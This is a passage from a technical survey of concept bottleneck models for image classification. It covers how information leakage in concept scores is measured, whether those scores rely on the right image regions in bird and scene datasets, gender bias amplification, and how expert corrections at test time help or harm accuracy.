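An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, detects only leakage between concepts. For every ordered pair of concepts, a researcher trains a small network to predict one concept's true value from the other's predicted score, then compares its AUC with that of a network that predicts from the other's true value. With 112 bird concepts, that takes 12,432 networks for the predicted scores alone. Parisini and colleagues found that the score was often fairly high for hard models, which shouldn't leak, and varied a lot between repeated measurements of the same model. A related measure that uses groups of concepts was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

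*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses decision trees. The program first builds a tree from the hard concept values, then lets the soft scores split its final branches further. The leakage of a score is the uncertainty about the answer that its split removes:

H(Y | hard concepts) − H(Y | hard concepts, soft score)

In the four-class example, the hard concept puts A and B in one branch, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. Splitting that branch at a score of 0.85 separates them, so the leakage is 1 bit. A developer can see from the tree which decisions depend on the score's decimals. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also uses information theory to estimate what concept embeddings encode beyond the specified concepts.

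Debole and colleagues first look for leakage in concepts that shouldn't help predict the answer. They give the example of a gender classifier whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. Their test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. It then trains two linear classifiers on the first few concepts, one with the true values and one with the model's scores, and compares their F1 scores. The result is zero if the classifier using the model's scores never does better than the other, however many concepts they receive. The experiment with the missing 4s and 5s is an extreme case of the same idea.

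*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) introduces the Irrelevant Concept Contribution, a metric for whether relevant information supports the decision. If "a stove" adds 4 points to the class "frying" in a linear f and "a bookmark" adds 1, a fifth of the total comes from a concept with no bearing on frying. Schoen and colleagues compared several architectures and training methods, and report that models can match the best accuracy on commonly used datasets with only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer. If this result is confirmed, developers have little reason to accept long lists of irrelevant contributions. But the score for "a stove" can itself contain extra information, and the metric would still count its contribution as relevant.

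| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CTL and ICL | True concept labels | Information spread over several scores |
| Oracle Impurity Score | True concept labels and a network for each ordered pair | Leakage about the answer |
| Tree measure | Hard and soft values of each concept | Leakage that adds nothing once the hard values are known |
| Weakest concepts first | True labels and some concepts unrelated to the answer | Information that a linear classifier can't read |
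| Irrelevant Concept Contribution | A way to decide which concepts are relevant | Extra information in a relevant concept's score |
| Intervention score | True labels and a second f trained on them | Leakage that doesn't make corrections worse |

The tree measure, like any measure that first accounts for all the concepts, can miss leakage on CUB because CUB's concept labels are class-level. The true values of the 112 concepts identify nearly every species, so almost no uncertainty remains for leakage to remove. The measure will be close to zero even if the score for "black wings" is a code for the species. CTL avoids this problem by examining one concept at a time. A yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit of information about the species, so a score with 3 bits of information about the species would have a CTL of at least (3 − 1)/7.6 = 0.26.

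CTL has a different weakness: noisy labels can raise it even when nothing has leaked. Suppose a concept is always present in one of two equally common classes and never in the other, but annotators get 20% of the labels wrong. The labels then carry only 0.28 bits of information about the class, while an encoder that detects the concept perfectly carries 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.72. This could easily happen with CUB's original photo-by-photo labels. Also, none of these measures shows which part of the image produced a score. Saliency studies and tests that alter the image address that question.

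### Gender in a model of everyday actions

A bottleneck could in theory make a classifier fairer, because a list of objects and places leaves out a person's face. Tong, Salaun and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), using ImSitu, a set of photos of people doing things such as frying or pedaling. They kept 20,792 photos of 200 actions, and 52% of the photos showed men. GPT-3 supplied up to 1,976 concepts, mostly objects and places, and CLIP scored them.

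The bias amplification measure comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). One classifier predicts a person's gender from the model's predicted action. Another predicts it from the true action, after the researchers have added enough random errors to match the model's F1 score. If the first is right 70% of the time and the second 62% (invented numbers), the model amplifies bias by 8 points. The paper found that balancing the training data made gender harder to predict from the true labels but hardly changed the amplification.

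| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 30.7% | 7.1 |
| Classifier on CLIP's features | 44.1% | 8.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.5% | 8.2 |

The bottleneck reduced bias amplification by only half a point. Tong and colleagues suspect leakage, since most of the concepts have nothing to do with gender. For one photo of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the answer. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest, and without those 307 the model answered "cooking" instead of "frying".

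Tong and colleagues then looked for the concepts that best predicted gender. Some were clothes, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". A language model picked out the 46 most gendered names on the list. When they deleted those concepts and retrained the model, its bias didn't fall. They think the new weights picked up gender from other concepts, which is plausible because a long list of concept scores can determine CLIP's whole image vector even without those 46. Setting the 46 scores to zero in the original model, without retraining, reduced the amplification by only 0.3 points.

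Keeping only the highest concept scores for each photo and zeroing the rest worked better, with 43.4% accuracy and an amplification of 7.8. Training against a second network that predicted gender from the answers reduced amplification further, to 6.3, with 42.7% accuracy. These results fit the leakage explanation but don't prove it, because the measure uses only the final answers. Some of the bias may come through concepts like "a necktie", whose scores can be perfectly accurate and still indicate gender.

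### Checking a new model

A developer can combine these tests, and should run them on whatever f receives. In a concept embedding model, f receives vectors, so CTL and ICL have to be adapted to them. Testing only the displayed probabilities could miss leakage in the vectors.

1. Set aside images that the model hasn't seen, and have people label the concepts in each one. Have two people label some of the same images, since their disagreements give an idea of how noisy the labels are.
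2. Train two classifiers on the true concept values, one with the same form as f and one that is more flexible. If the full model is more accurate than both on new images, it is probably using information that the true values lack. In the four-class example, the figures would be 100% and 50%.
3. Compute CTL for each concept and ICL for each pair. Repeat the CTL calculation with the answers shuffled among the images, where any information that the scores seem to have is estimation error. An independently trained model with hard scores provides a second reference point.
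4. Plot the scores of the concepts with the highest CTL, with a colour for each class. Separate clusters among the images where the concept is present, such as one at 0.95 and another at 0.75, show which classes the score distinguishes.
5. Train a classifier on the scores of concepts that should be useless for the task, and compare it with one trained on their true values.
6. Give f the true value of every concept. A drop in task accuracy is strong evidence of leakage, but if there is no drop, the results of the earlier steps still count.
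7. If the answer must not depend on a trait such as gender, try to predict that trait from the true concepts, from the scores and from the final answers. If the scores predict it much better than the true concepts do, deleting the concepts with gendered names is unlikely to be enough.

Training runs differ, so the developer should repeat these steps on several models trained with different random seeds. The developer can then decide separately whether to remove any leakage they find. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not all leakage needs to be removed.

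## Checking what a concept score responds to

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. A score for "curved beak" can be accurate and free of leakage but still depend on the bird's feet, if species with curved beaks also have distinctive feet. To test whether a score is grounded, researchers have to check what in the image it depends on.

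### Saliency maps

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made such maps for bird concepts in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), mainly using Integrated Gradients. This method gradually changes a baseline image, such as random noise, into the photo and adds up how strongly the concept score responds to each pixel along the way.

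In their examples, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg color" missed the leg, even though the models had predicted these concepts correctly. Independently trained models had the same problem, and their concept encoder g never receives the task loss, so joint training can't be the only cause. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that different concepts often had similar maps for the same photo, and that models scored parts that weren't visible in the photo.

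These findings rest on individual examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) adds that without tests on instance-level labels, people might wrongly conclude that these models can't learn concepts from the right features.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often concept scores respond to the right part of a photo. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts in each photo. For each concept that is present, they drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the most salient point and checked whether it contained the right body part. In ordinary bottleneck models, it did so 12% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the backbone. If the photos were the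 usual 224 by 224 pixels, the box covers 16% of the picture, so some of these models did no better than a randomly placed box might.

### Hiding part of the image

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the score falls. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%. After they removed the bird's head from the photo, the probability was still 82.7%.

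Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured this across whole datasets in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* Hiding the relevant body part changed a plain model's score for a bird concept by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a concept embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034, so its scores were about as stable when the relevant part was hidden as when an unrelated part was. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls, the plain model's changes were 0.144 and 0.095, so the relevant region mattered somewhat more.

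They also searched for the most damaging changes outside a concept's region, using simple drawings of squares and triangles. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, yet in the deepest ones these changes could move a score by over 0.9. Despite this sensitivity, their masking figures for the same kind of model show that it mostly used the right shape. Hiding that shape changed the concept's score by 0.50, while hiding another shape changed it by only 0.05.

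Correlated concepts are one reason why a model can ignore the right region. Suppose a model knows the values of several other concepts and uses them as clues to the colour of a hidden tail. Each clue is available for at least a share β of birds and is wrong at most a share α of the time. With s clues, Raman and colleagues give the bound

error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue is available, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so the model could predict the tail correctly 92% of the time without detecting it. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made each concept's scores more consistent across images with the same true value for that concept.

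In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models whose concept labels come from other models. When they blacked out the relevant body part in bird photos, a label-free model's scores kept 87% of their value. VLG-CBM's scores kept 90%, even though it is trained with boxes drawn around the concepts. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the problem, because Jeon and colleagues first passed the scores through a sigmoid, which compresses high values. The label-free model's average fell from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, which corresponds to a raw score falling from about 1.8 to 1.1.

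### What the bird labels reward

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues traces much of this behaviour on CUB to the labels. The class-level labels match the original per-image labels only about 82% of the time. Agreement is still only about 84% for the labels that workers were most certain of, so annotator uncertainty isn't the main reason for the mismatch.

In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species list marks as absent. Males and females may have different plumage, for example, and a majority vote keeps only the more common version. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) warns that the vote can also harm a model's fairness. In the other disagreements, the species list includes a concept that the worker didn't see, often because the part was hidden. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues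 used that information only when testing corrections, not in training. The per-image labels also contain errors, such as the body and tail concepts that a worker marked for a photo showing only a bird's head.

With class-level labels, a model can get every concept right by recognising the species and looking its concepts up, and recognition needn't even be very good. Suppose a model names 75% of birds correctly and confuses the rest with similar species that share 85% of their concepts (invented figures). Its concept accuracy is

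0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 85% = 96%

The standard models in the audit had about 95% concept accuracy, close to this figure.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model detects a concept in the image or infers it from the species. Its 38,400 realistic generated bird images each show one attribute that the species doesn't normally have. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model predicted a blue crown and the rest of the blue jay's usual concept list. Neither models trained on class-level labels nor models trained on per-image labels reliably detected the new attributes. To limit the risk that generated images would confuse models for other reasons, Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate classifier had recognised in every generated sample. People also checked 40 images for each attribute.

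Saralajew and colleagues then measured how well the visible concepts predict the species. They trained classifiers on the per-image labels, without the photos. The best one, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used bottleneck and embedding models exceed 70%. The visible concepts could support accuracy above 37.5%, because the workers made labeling mistakes and their yes-or-no labels omit gradations that a model can detect, such as how curved a beak is. Still, the concepts as annotated leave about half of the models' accuracy unexplained.

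### The bypass gap

Some of the extra accuracy could come from information that is not in the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues measure this with the bypass gap, which is the difference in percentage points between a model's accuracy and the accuracy of a linear probe on its displayed scores (model minus probe).

| Model | Labels | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Bypass gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
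| Concept embeddings | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embeddings | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

In the embedding model, the missing information is in the concept vectors. A probe trained on the vectors instead of the scores reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the model's own accuracy. The joint bottleneck is a plain bottleneck with no other path to the answer, so its gap probably comes from differences in how the probe and the label predictor f were trained, which Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge as a possible cause. A gap of three or four points is therefore weak evidence of a bypass.

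With per-image labels, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 lowered the probe's accuracy on the embedding model's scores from 52.2% to 38.8%. With class-level labels, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 69.5%, because the rounded scores still reproduce the species' concept list. Rounding removes the information in the decimals, but it doesn't make a beak score depend on the beak in the image.

### Limiting what each score can see

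Even without a bypass, the scores can carry information about the species that is unrelated to the named concept. Most image networks combine information from nearly the whole photo before scoring a concept. Saralajew and colleagues compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with BagNets, in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the photo. Their model compares every patch with a learned vector for each concept and uses the best match as the concept's score. They trained it on class-level concept labels alone, then froze the scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species.

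| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the photo | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the photo. Limiting the features to patches of this size lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five, so much of the information about species in ResNet-50's scores came from a wider area of the photo. Below this size, patches are too small to show shapes and patterns, and concept accuracy fell faster.

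Joint training restored some of the species information, raising BagNet-33's species accuracy to 55% but lowering its concept accuracy to 70.6%. Margeloiu and colleagues had found a similar effect on x-rays. They trained models with one concept each, and the jointly trained ones had grade errors of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.42 with all ten concepts. The lowest error possible from the true value of a single concept is 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept.

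A score can also rise without the image resembling the concept any more closely. In a standard bottleneck, the score is the dot product of the image's features h and the concept's weights w:

score = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

Only the angle θ measures how well the image matches the concept, but doubling the length of h also doubles every score. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. The model had relied on the length of h to tell species apart, although the narrower range of scores may also have made f harder to train.

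The sweep doesn't show exactly how much each design choice contributes to the accuracy, because Saralajew and colleagues didn't test every combination, and changing the network may alter more than the patch size. They also note that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotated concepts support. That similarity is weak evidence that its scores contain the right information, because the two figures come from different labels. With per-image labels, the same model's scores supported only 25%.

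### The head as a stand-in for the bird

BagNet-33 lets researchers trace each score to the patch that produced it, without a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, counting only concepts the model correctly predicted as present.

| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
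| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. A bird's head is highly distinctive, and any patch that identifies the species also predicts every concept on that species' list. With per-image labels, the model relied less on the head because the head no longer predicted the other labels as reliably. Tails and legs remained a problem under both kinds of labels, perhaps because they are small and near the edge of the bird.

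The last test was to blur the body part that a concept names. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, and a random blur lowered it half as much. Yet blurring that part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This can happen because f receives the concept vectors, not just the displayed probabilities, so a user who watched only the concept scores couldn't tell why the prediction had changed.

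The average fall of 0.437 for BagNet-33 trained on class-level labels can't be compared directly with the embedding model's, because BagNet-33's scores run from −1 to 1 and the embedding model's from 0 to 1. The two models also had different backbones, and only BagNet-33 received photos cropped to the bird. In addition, a probability close to 1 changes little when its logit falls. A fall in the logit from 5 to 3.5 lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.97. The fair comparison is within each model, between blurring the right part and blurring something else. Blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.355 more than a random blur did in BagNet-33, compared with 0.017 in the embedding model. Most of BagNet-33's sensitivity was to the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of concepts about those parts by 0.135.

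### Building in the right evidence

Per-image labels help, but they are noisy and expensive, so several groups have changed the model instead. Huang and colleagues blamed average pooling, which mixes the features of all regions before the model scores any concept. Their model keeps the regions separate and compares each one with 2,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, that represent small visual patterns. Extra losses keep the features aligned with the image and push concepts about the same body part towards the same place.

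With a ResNet-18, the share of boxes containing the right part rose from 23% to 63%, and task accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.6%. The box figures aren't fully comparable, because Huang and colleagues used saliency maps for the ordinary model and the prototypes' own maps for their model. More convincingly, hiding the right region substantially lowered their model's concept accuracy.

Jeon and colleagues give each concept one prototype and use CLIP's scores for small patches to link it to the right region. When the relevant part of a bird was missing, their model's concept scores kept 79% of their value, compared with 87% for the label-free model. On photos of skin disease, the figures were 66% and 81%. Their model's scores therefore depended more on the right region, but still kept most of their value without it.

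*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that shows users the evidence for each concept. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, and the model matches each part to a learned prototype. Every prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the image part inherits the list. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means that a part looks like the first picture or the second. Users can see each picture and its concepts in a table and correct the entries. For a model trained on deliberately noisy labels for coloured digits, correcting the wrong entries raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

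The design is nearly as accurate as a plain bottleneck. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the plain bottleneck, and on CUB the two were practically equal at about 90%. But Colamonaco and colleagues treated each CUB photo as a single part, so each prototype is a whole picture of a bird. The model finds a similar picture and copies its concepts, which is close to the lookup strategy. The table shows only which pictures the model uses. A neural network still computes the similarity, and it may not use the features a person would.

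Ramachandram assigns each concept to a body part in advance, so that "black wing" can draw only on the component named "wing". The name alone doesn't ensure that the component attends to the wing. When no body parts were marked in the training photos, the components' points of strongest attention were in the right place only 8.0% of the time. Marking the parts in about 27 photos raised this to 52.8%, and marking them in all 5,394 raised it to 70.4%. Task accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.9%, so it gave little indication of whether attention was in the right place.

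Attention to the wing still doesn't guarantee that the information comes from the wing. The underlying network, DINOv3, is a transformer, so its features for one patch include information from other patches. A score can also contain information beyond its concept. With all the parts marked, joint training gave 89.0% task accuracy and sequential training gave 77.1%, and the joint model's scores contained about twice as much information about the species. When Ramachandram randomly corrupted half the concepts, the sequential model lost nearly all its accuracy, while the joint model was barely affected.

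## Correcting concepts at test time

To correct a concept, a user picks it, finds its true value, replaces its predicted score in the concept layer with that value, and reruns the label predictor f. The concept encoder g doesn't run again, so in a plain bottleneck every other concept score stays the same. In nearly all published experiments, a program called an oracle stands in for the user and looks up the true value in the dataset's concept labels.

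On the x-rays, the program can copy the true value into the layer. The sequential and joint bird models are harder to correct because their f takes logits, and a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If 95% of the training photos have a "black wing" logit below 4, a confirmed black wing gets a logit of 4.

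The program also corrects related bird concepts together. A person can report a wing's colour in one answer, which settles "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept. The 112 concepts form 28 such groups. The program corrects a concept only if the photo shows the relevant body part.

### Results on x-rays and birds

On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate validation images. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the true concept values came from a single radiologist, so the researchers suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they say only careful studies with people could establish this.

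The independent model, whose f was trained on true concept values, gained the most from corrections. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected, because its scores had come to match the concepts less closely. Corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it was a small neural network, which Koh and colleagues could not explain. The two versions had similar accuracy before correction.

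On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups, partly because the program chose groups at random and many were irrelevant to the photo. The independent model again gained most. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections than one that passed logits, so the percentile rule may be part of the problem.

Results on CUB make corrections look more effective than they usually are. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting every concept reduced the error on CUB to zero, which is possible because the class-level concept labels identify the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin disease photos with concept labels from experts, correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%. With sequential or joint training, corrections raised the average error on SkinCon. On synthetic data with half of the relevant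 concepts missing, about 13% error remained.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of the questions matters. The simplest useful rule is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that this rule halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. The saving was much smaller when each answer settled a whole group of concepts, with the rule needing seven groups instead of 11. Sharing a fixed number of questions among a batch of photos worked better than asking the same number about each photo, because hard photos could get more questions.

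Asking about the most uncertain concept can be pointless, because the answer may not change the prediction. In the toy x-ray model, the scores were 0.9 for bone spur, 0.3 for narrowed joint space and 0.2 for sclerosis. Joint space is the most uncertain, but the grade would stay "severe" whether or not the space was narrowed. The grade would change only if the bone spur were ruled out.

A better rule for this case estimates how much an answer would change the prediction. If p is the probability that the concept is present, the expected change is

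(1 − p) × KL(prediction if absent ‖ current prediction) + p × KL(prediction if present ‖ current prediction)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a sigmoid turns the toy model's total of 1.0 into a 73% probability of "severe". Ruling out the spur would lower this to 15%, and confirming it would raise it to 79%. The expected change is 0.080 for the spur, 0.062 for joint space and 0.013 for sclerosis, so the program asks about the spur. The rule runs f about twice for every concept on the list, which costs little compared with an expert's time. It worked best on the skin photos, though its lead over random order was smaller than the lead of the uncertainty rule on birds.

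Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine both considerations with the price of an answer:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

They tune the three weights on validation images. Influence is the difference between the predicted class's current probability and its expected probability after the answer. Because the formula averages over the possible answers before taking the difference, a possible rise and a possible fall can partly cancel. For chest x-rays, they set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for findings that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to label.

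Their method chooses its questions to suit each photo. For one bird, a fixed order began with bill shape and wing colour, which were already visible. Their program instead asked about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the folded wings. With five questions, it clearly beat fixed orders on birds, knees and chest x-rays. The paper's abstract puts the gain at 5–10% over competitive methods, while its results section puts it at 20–25% over any fixed order, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A program that used the true answers to choose its questions did much better, so there is room for improvement.

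### Passing a correction on to related concepts

If a user confirms that a bird is mainly yellow, its crown is probably yellow too, but a plain bottleneck doesn't update the crown score. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, so correcting one concept's logit also shifts the logits of concepts that covary with it. Marcou and colleagues later extended this distribution to unnamed units.

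The percentile rule can move a logit in the wrong direction. Suppose the 95th percentile for "yellow" is 3, but the model has predicted a logit of 4 for this bird. Confirming that the bird is yellow then lowers the logit by 1, and the covariance lowers the logit for "yellow crown" too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the right direction, to the edge of a 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this is a shift of 2.58 standard deviations.

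Suppose the predicted logits are −1 for "yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. When a user confirms "yellow", its logit rises by 2.58, and the logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06, to 1.56. The probability of a yellow crown rises from 38% to 83% without the user being asked about the crown.

Before any correction, this model was about as accurate as other bottleneck models. With corrections, its concept and task accuracy rose faster than theirs, especially over the first few corrections. An older design that predicts each concept from the ones before it also uses corrections to update later predictions, but it took 15 times as long to run and matched this model's accuracy only when users corrected nearly every concept. Part of the benefit on CUB probably comes from the class-level labels, which make concepts easier to predict from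 one another than they are in real photos.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions another approach, in which a separate network learns to update all the concepts after one is corrected.

In Marcou and colleagues' model, correcting all 22 bird concepts raised task accuracy above 90%, more than the 84.9% a linear classifier gets from the true concepts alone. After a few corrections, the model was more accurate than a concept embedding model. On the animal dataset, however, the first few corrections slightly lowered concept accuracy. Marcou and colleagues set corrected logits by percentiles, which may have moved confident predictions the wrong way.

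### Training a network to accept corrections

Concept embedding models prepare for corrections by training with some true concept values in place of predictions. Laguna and colleagues do something similar for ordinary networks, using their method of editing a layer's activations until a probe reads the corrected concepts. They define intervenability as

average of (loss before correction − loss after correction)

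If a correction raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the cross-entropy loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a gain of 1.39. They then fine-tune the network to minimise

(1 − β) × loss before correction + β × loss after correction

With β = 1, only the layers after the edited one need to change. The network's features stay the same, so the probe still works and the features can still be used for other tasks.

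On chest x-rays, the fine-tuned networks benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did, which matters for hospitals that already have a trained classifier. High intervenability isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that starts with a large loss has more to gain from corrections. Developers also need to compare accuracy before and after correction.

### When a true value makes the answer worse

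In the four-class example of leakage, the label predictor distinguished classes A and B by their different scores for a concept they share. Confirming that concept for an image of B raises the concept's score from 0.75 to 1. Class A then gets 3 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 points and class B gets 2 × 1 − 0.65 = 1.35, so the prediction changes from B to A.

C turns into D in the same way, so correcting the concept in every image lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, although the model's rounded predictions were already correct. The percentile rule doesn't help, because the images of A, a quarter of the total, score 0.95. The 95th percentile is therefore 0.95, and B still becomes A. Whatever single value is used for "present", f can't distinguish A from B, so it gets one of them wrong. Some training losses aim to prevent this kind of harm, and with the information penalty in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck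 Models* (2026), accuracy rose with each further group of corrected concepts.

Corrections can also do harm when the "true" value differs from the one f learned to use. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test on bird photos for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Setting the concepts of hidden body parts to 0, a common practice, raised the error to more than seven times its original level. A black tern's concept list includes "black wing" even if the photo doesn't show the wing, so changing that concept to 0 points f towards another species.

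Class-level labels create a similar problem for unusual birds. Most photos of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones. For those birds, a user may have to enter "black", which is false, to get the right species.

### Noisy images

A doctor may be able to read a grainy x-ray that a model misclassifies, so such images are an obvious place to use corrections. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* tested this by adding random black and white specks to images. On CUB with a quarter of its concept groups, corrupting 5% of the pixels cut a concept embedding model's accuracy from about 74% to 24% before any corrections.

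With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because corrected scores are constants that don't depend on the image. The embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images even after every correction, because f still receives a vector computed from the image, and the noise distorts that vector. The paper's name for this effect is leakage poisoning, and it also occurs in models with unnamed units beside the concepts.

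The paper proposes a model called MixCEM, which splits each vector into a part that is the same for every image and a part computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H) × image part

H is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, in bits. At a probability of 0.99, H is 0.08 and most of the image part remains. At 0.5, H is 1 and the image part disappears. Noisy images tend to make concept predictions less certain, so f relies more on the fixed part. Training also includes a loss for answers based on the fixed parts alone.

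By the paper's standard, a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces. On animal images with a short concept list, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the embedding model's. It also did better on blurred and low-resolution images. But if the model is confidently wrong about a noisy image, H is small and the distorted part still gets through. The expert also can't correct the concepts if the image is too damaged to read.

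### Robots and Sudoku boards

With real datasets, researchers can rarely tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or the concept list. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using drawings of robots, which a known rule assigns to one of two invented types based on their body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of them correctly. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a plain bottleneck after corrections from the true labels, from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time about each concept, and from a language model given the picture.

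| Concepts | Corrected by | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the rule | True labels | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Those in the rule | Simulated expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| Those in the rule | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Those annotators would list | True labels | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Those annotators would list | Simulated expert | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
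| The same list, labelled by CLIP | True labels | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck beat the ordinary network by about four points, but with the annotators' list it never matched the ordinary network. That list names the six foot shapes that appear in the training images, but 40% of the test robots have one of four others. Corrections can't indicate an unlisted shape, so even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of the robots with unlisted shapes correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Three designs that pass extra information to f didn't beat the ordinary network with this list either.

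With CLIP's labels, replacing the predicted concept scores with true values made the model much less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own predicted scores to 0 or 1. This corrected no mistakes, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount because, as in the four-class example, the model had relied on the decimals.

A developer's restriction on f can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. The concept encoder could only guess whether a robot had knees, so a developer might reasonably stop f from giving knees a negative weight. The restriction set the weight to zero and raised accuracy before corrections. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting, so the gain from correcting every concept fell from about eight points to one or two. A developer who compared the models only before corrections would choose the one that an expert can improve less.

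The paper's other task measures whether corrections save work. The model checks photos of Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 are correct. The model answers when it is confident enough to meet a 99% accuracy target and leaves the other boards to people. The work saved is the share of boards it answers minus the average share of concepts that people check.

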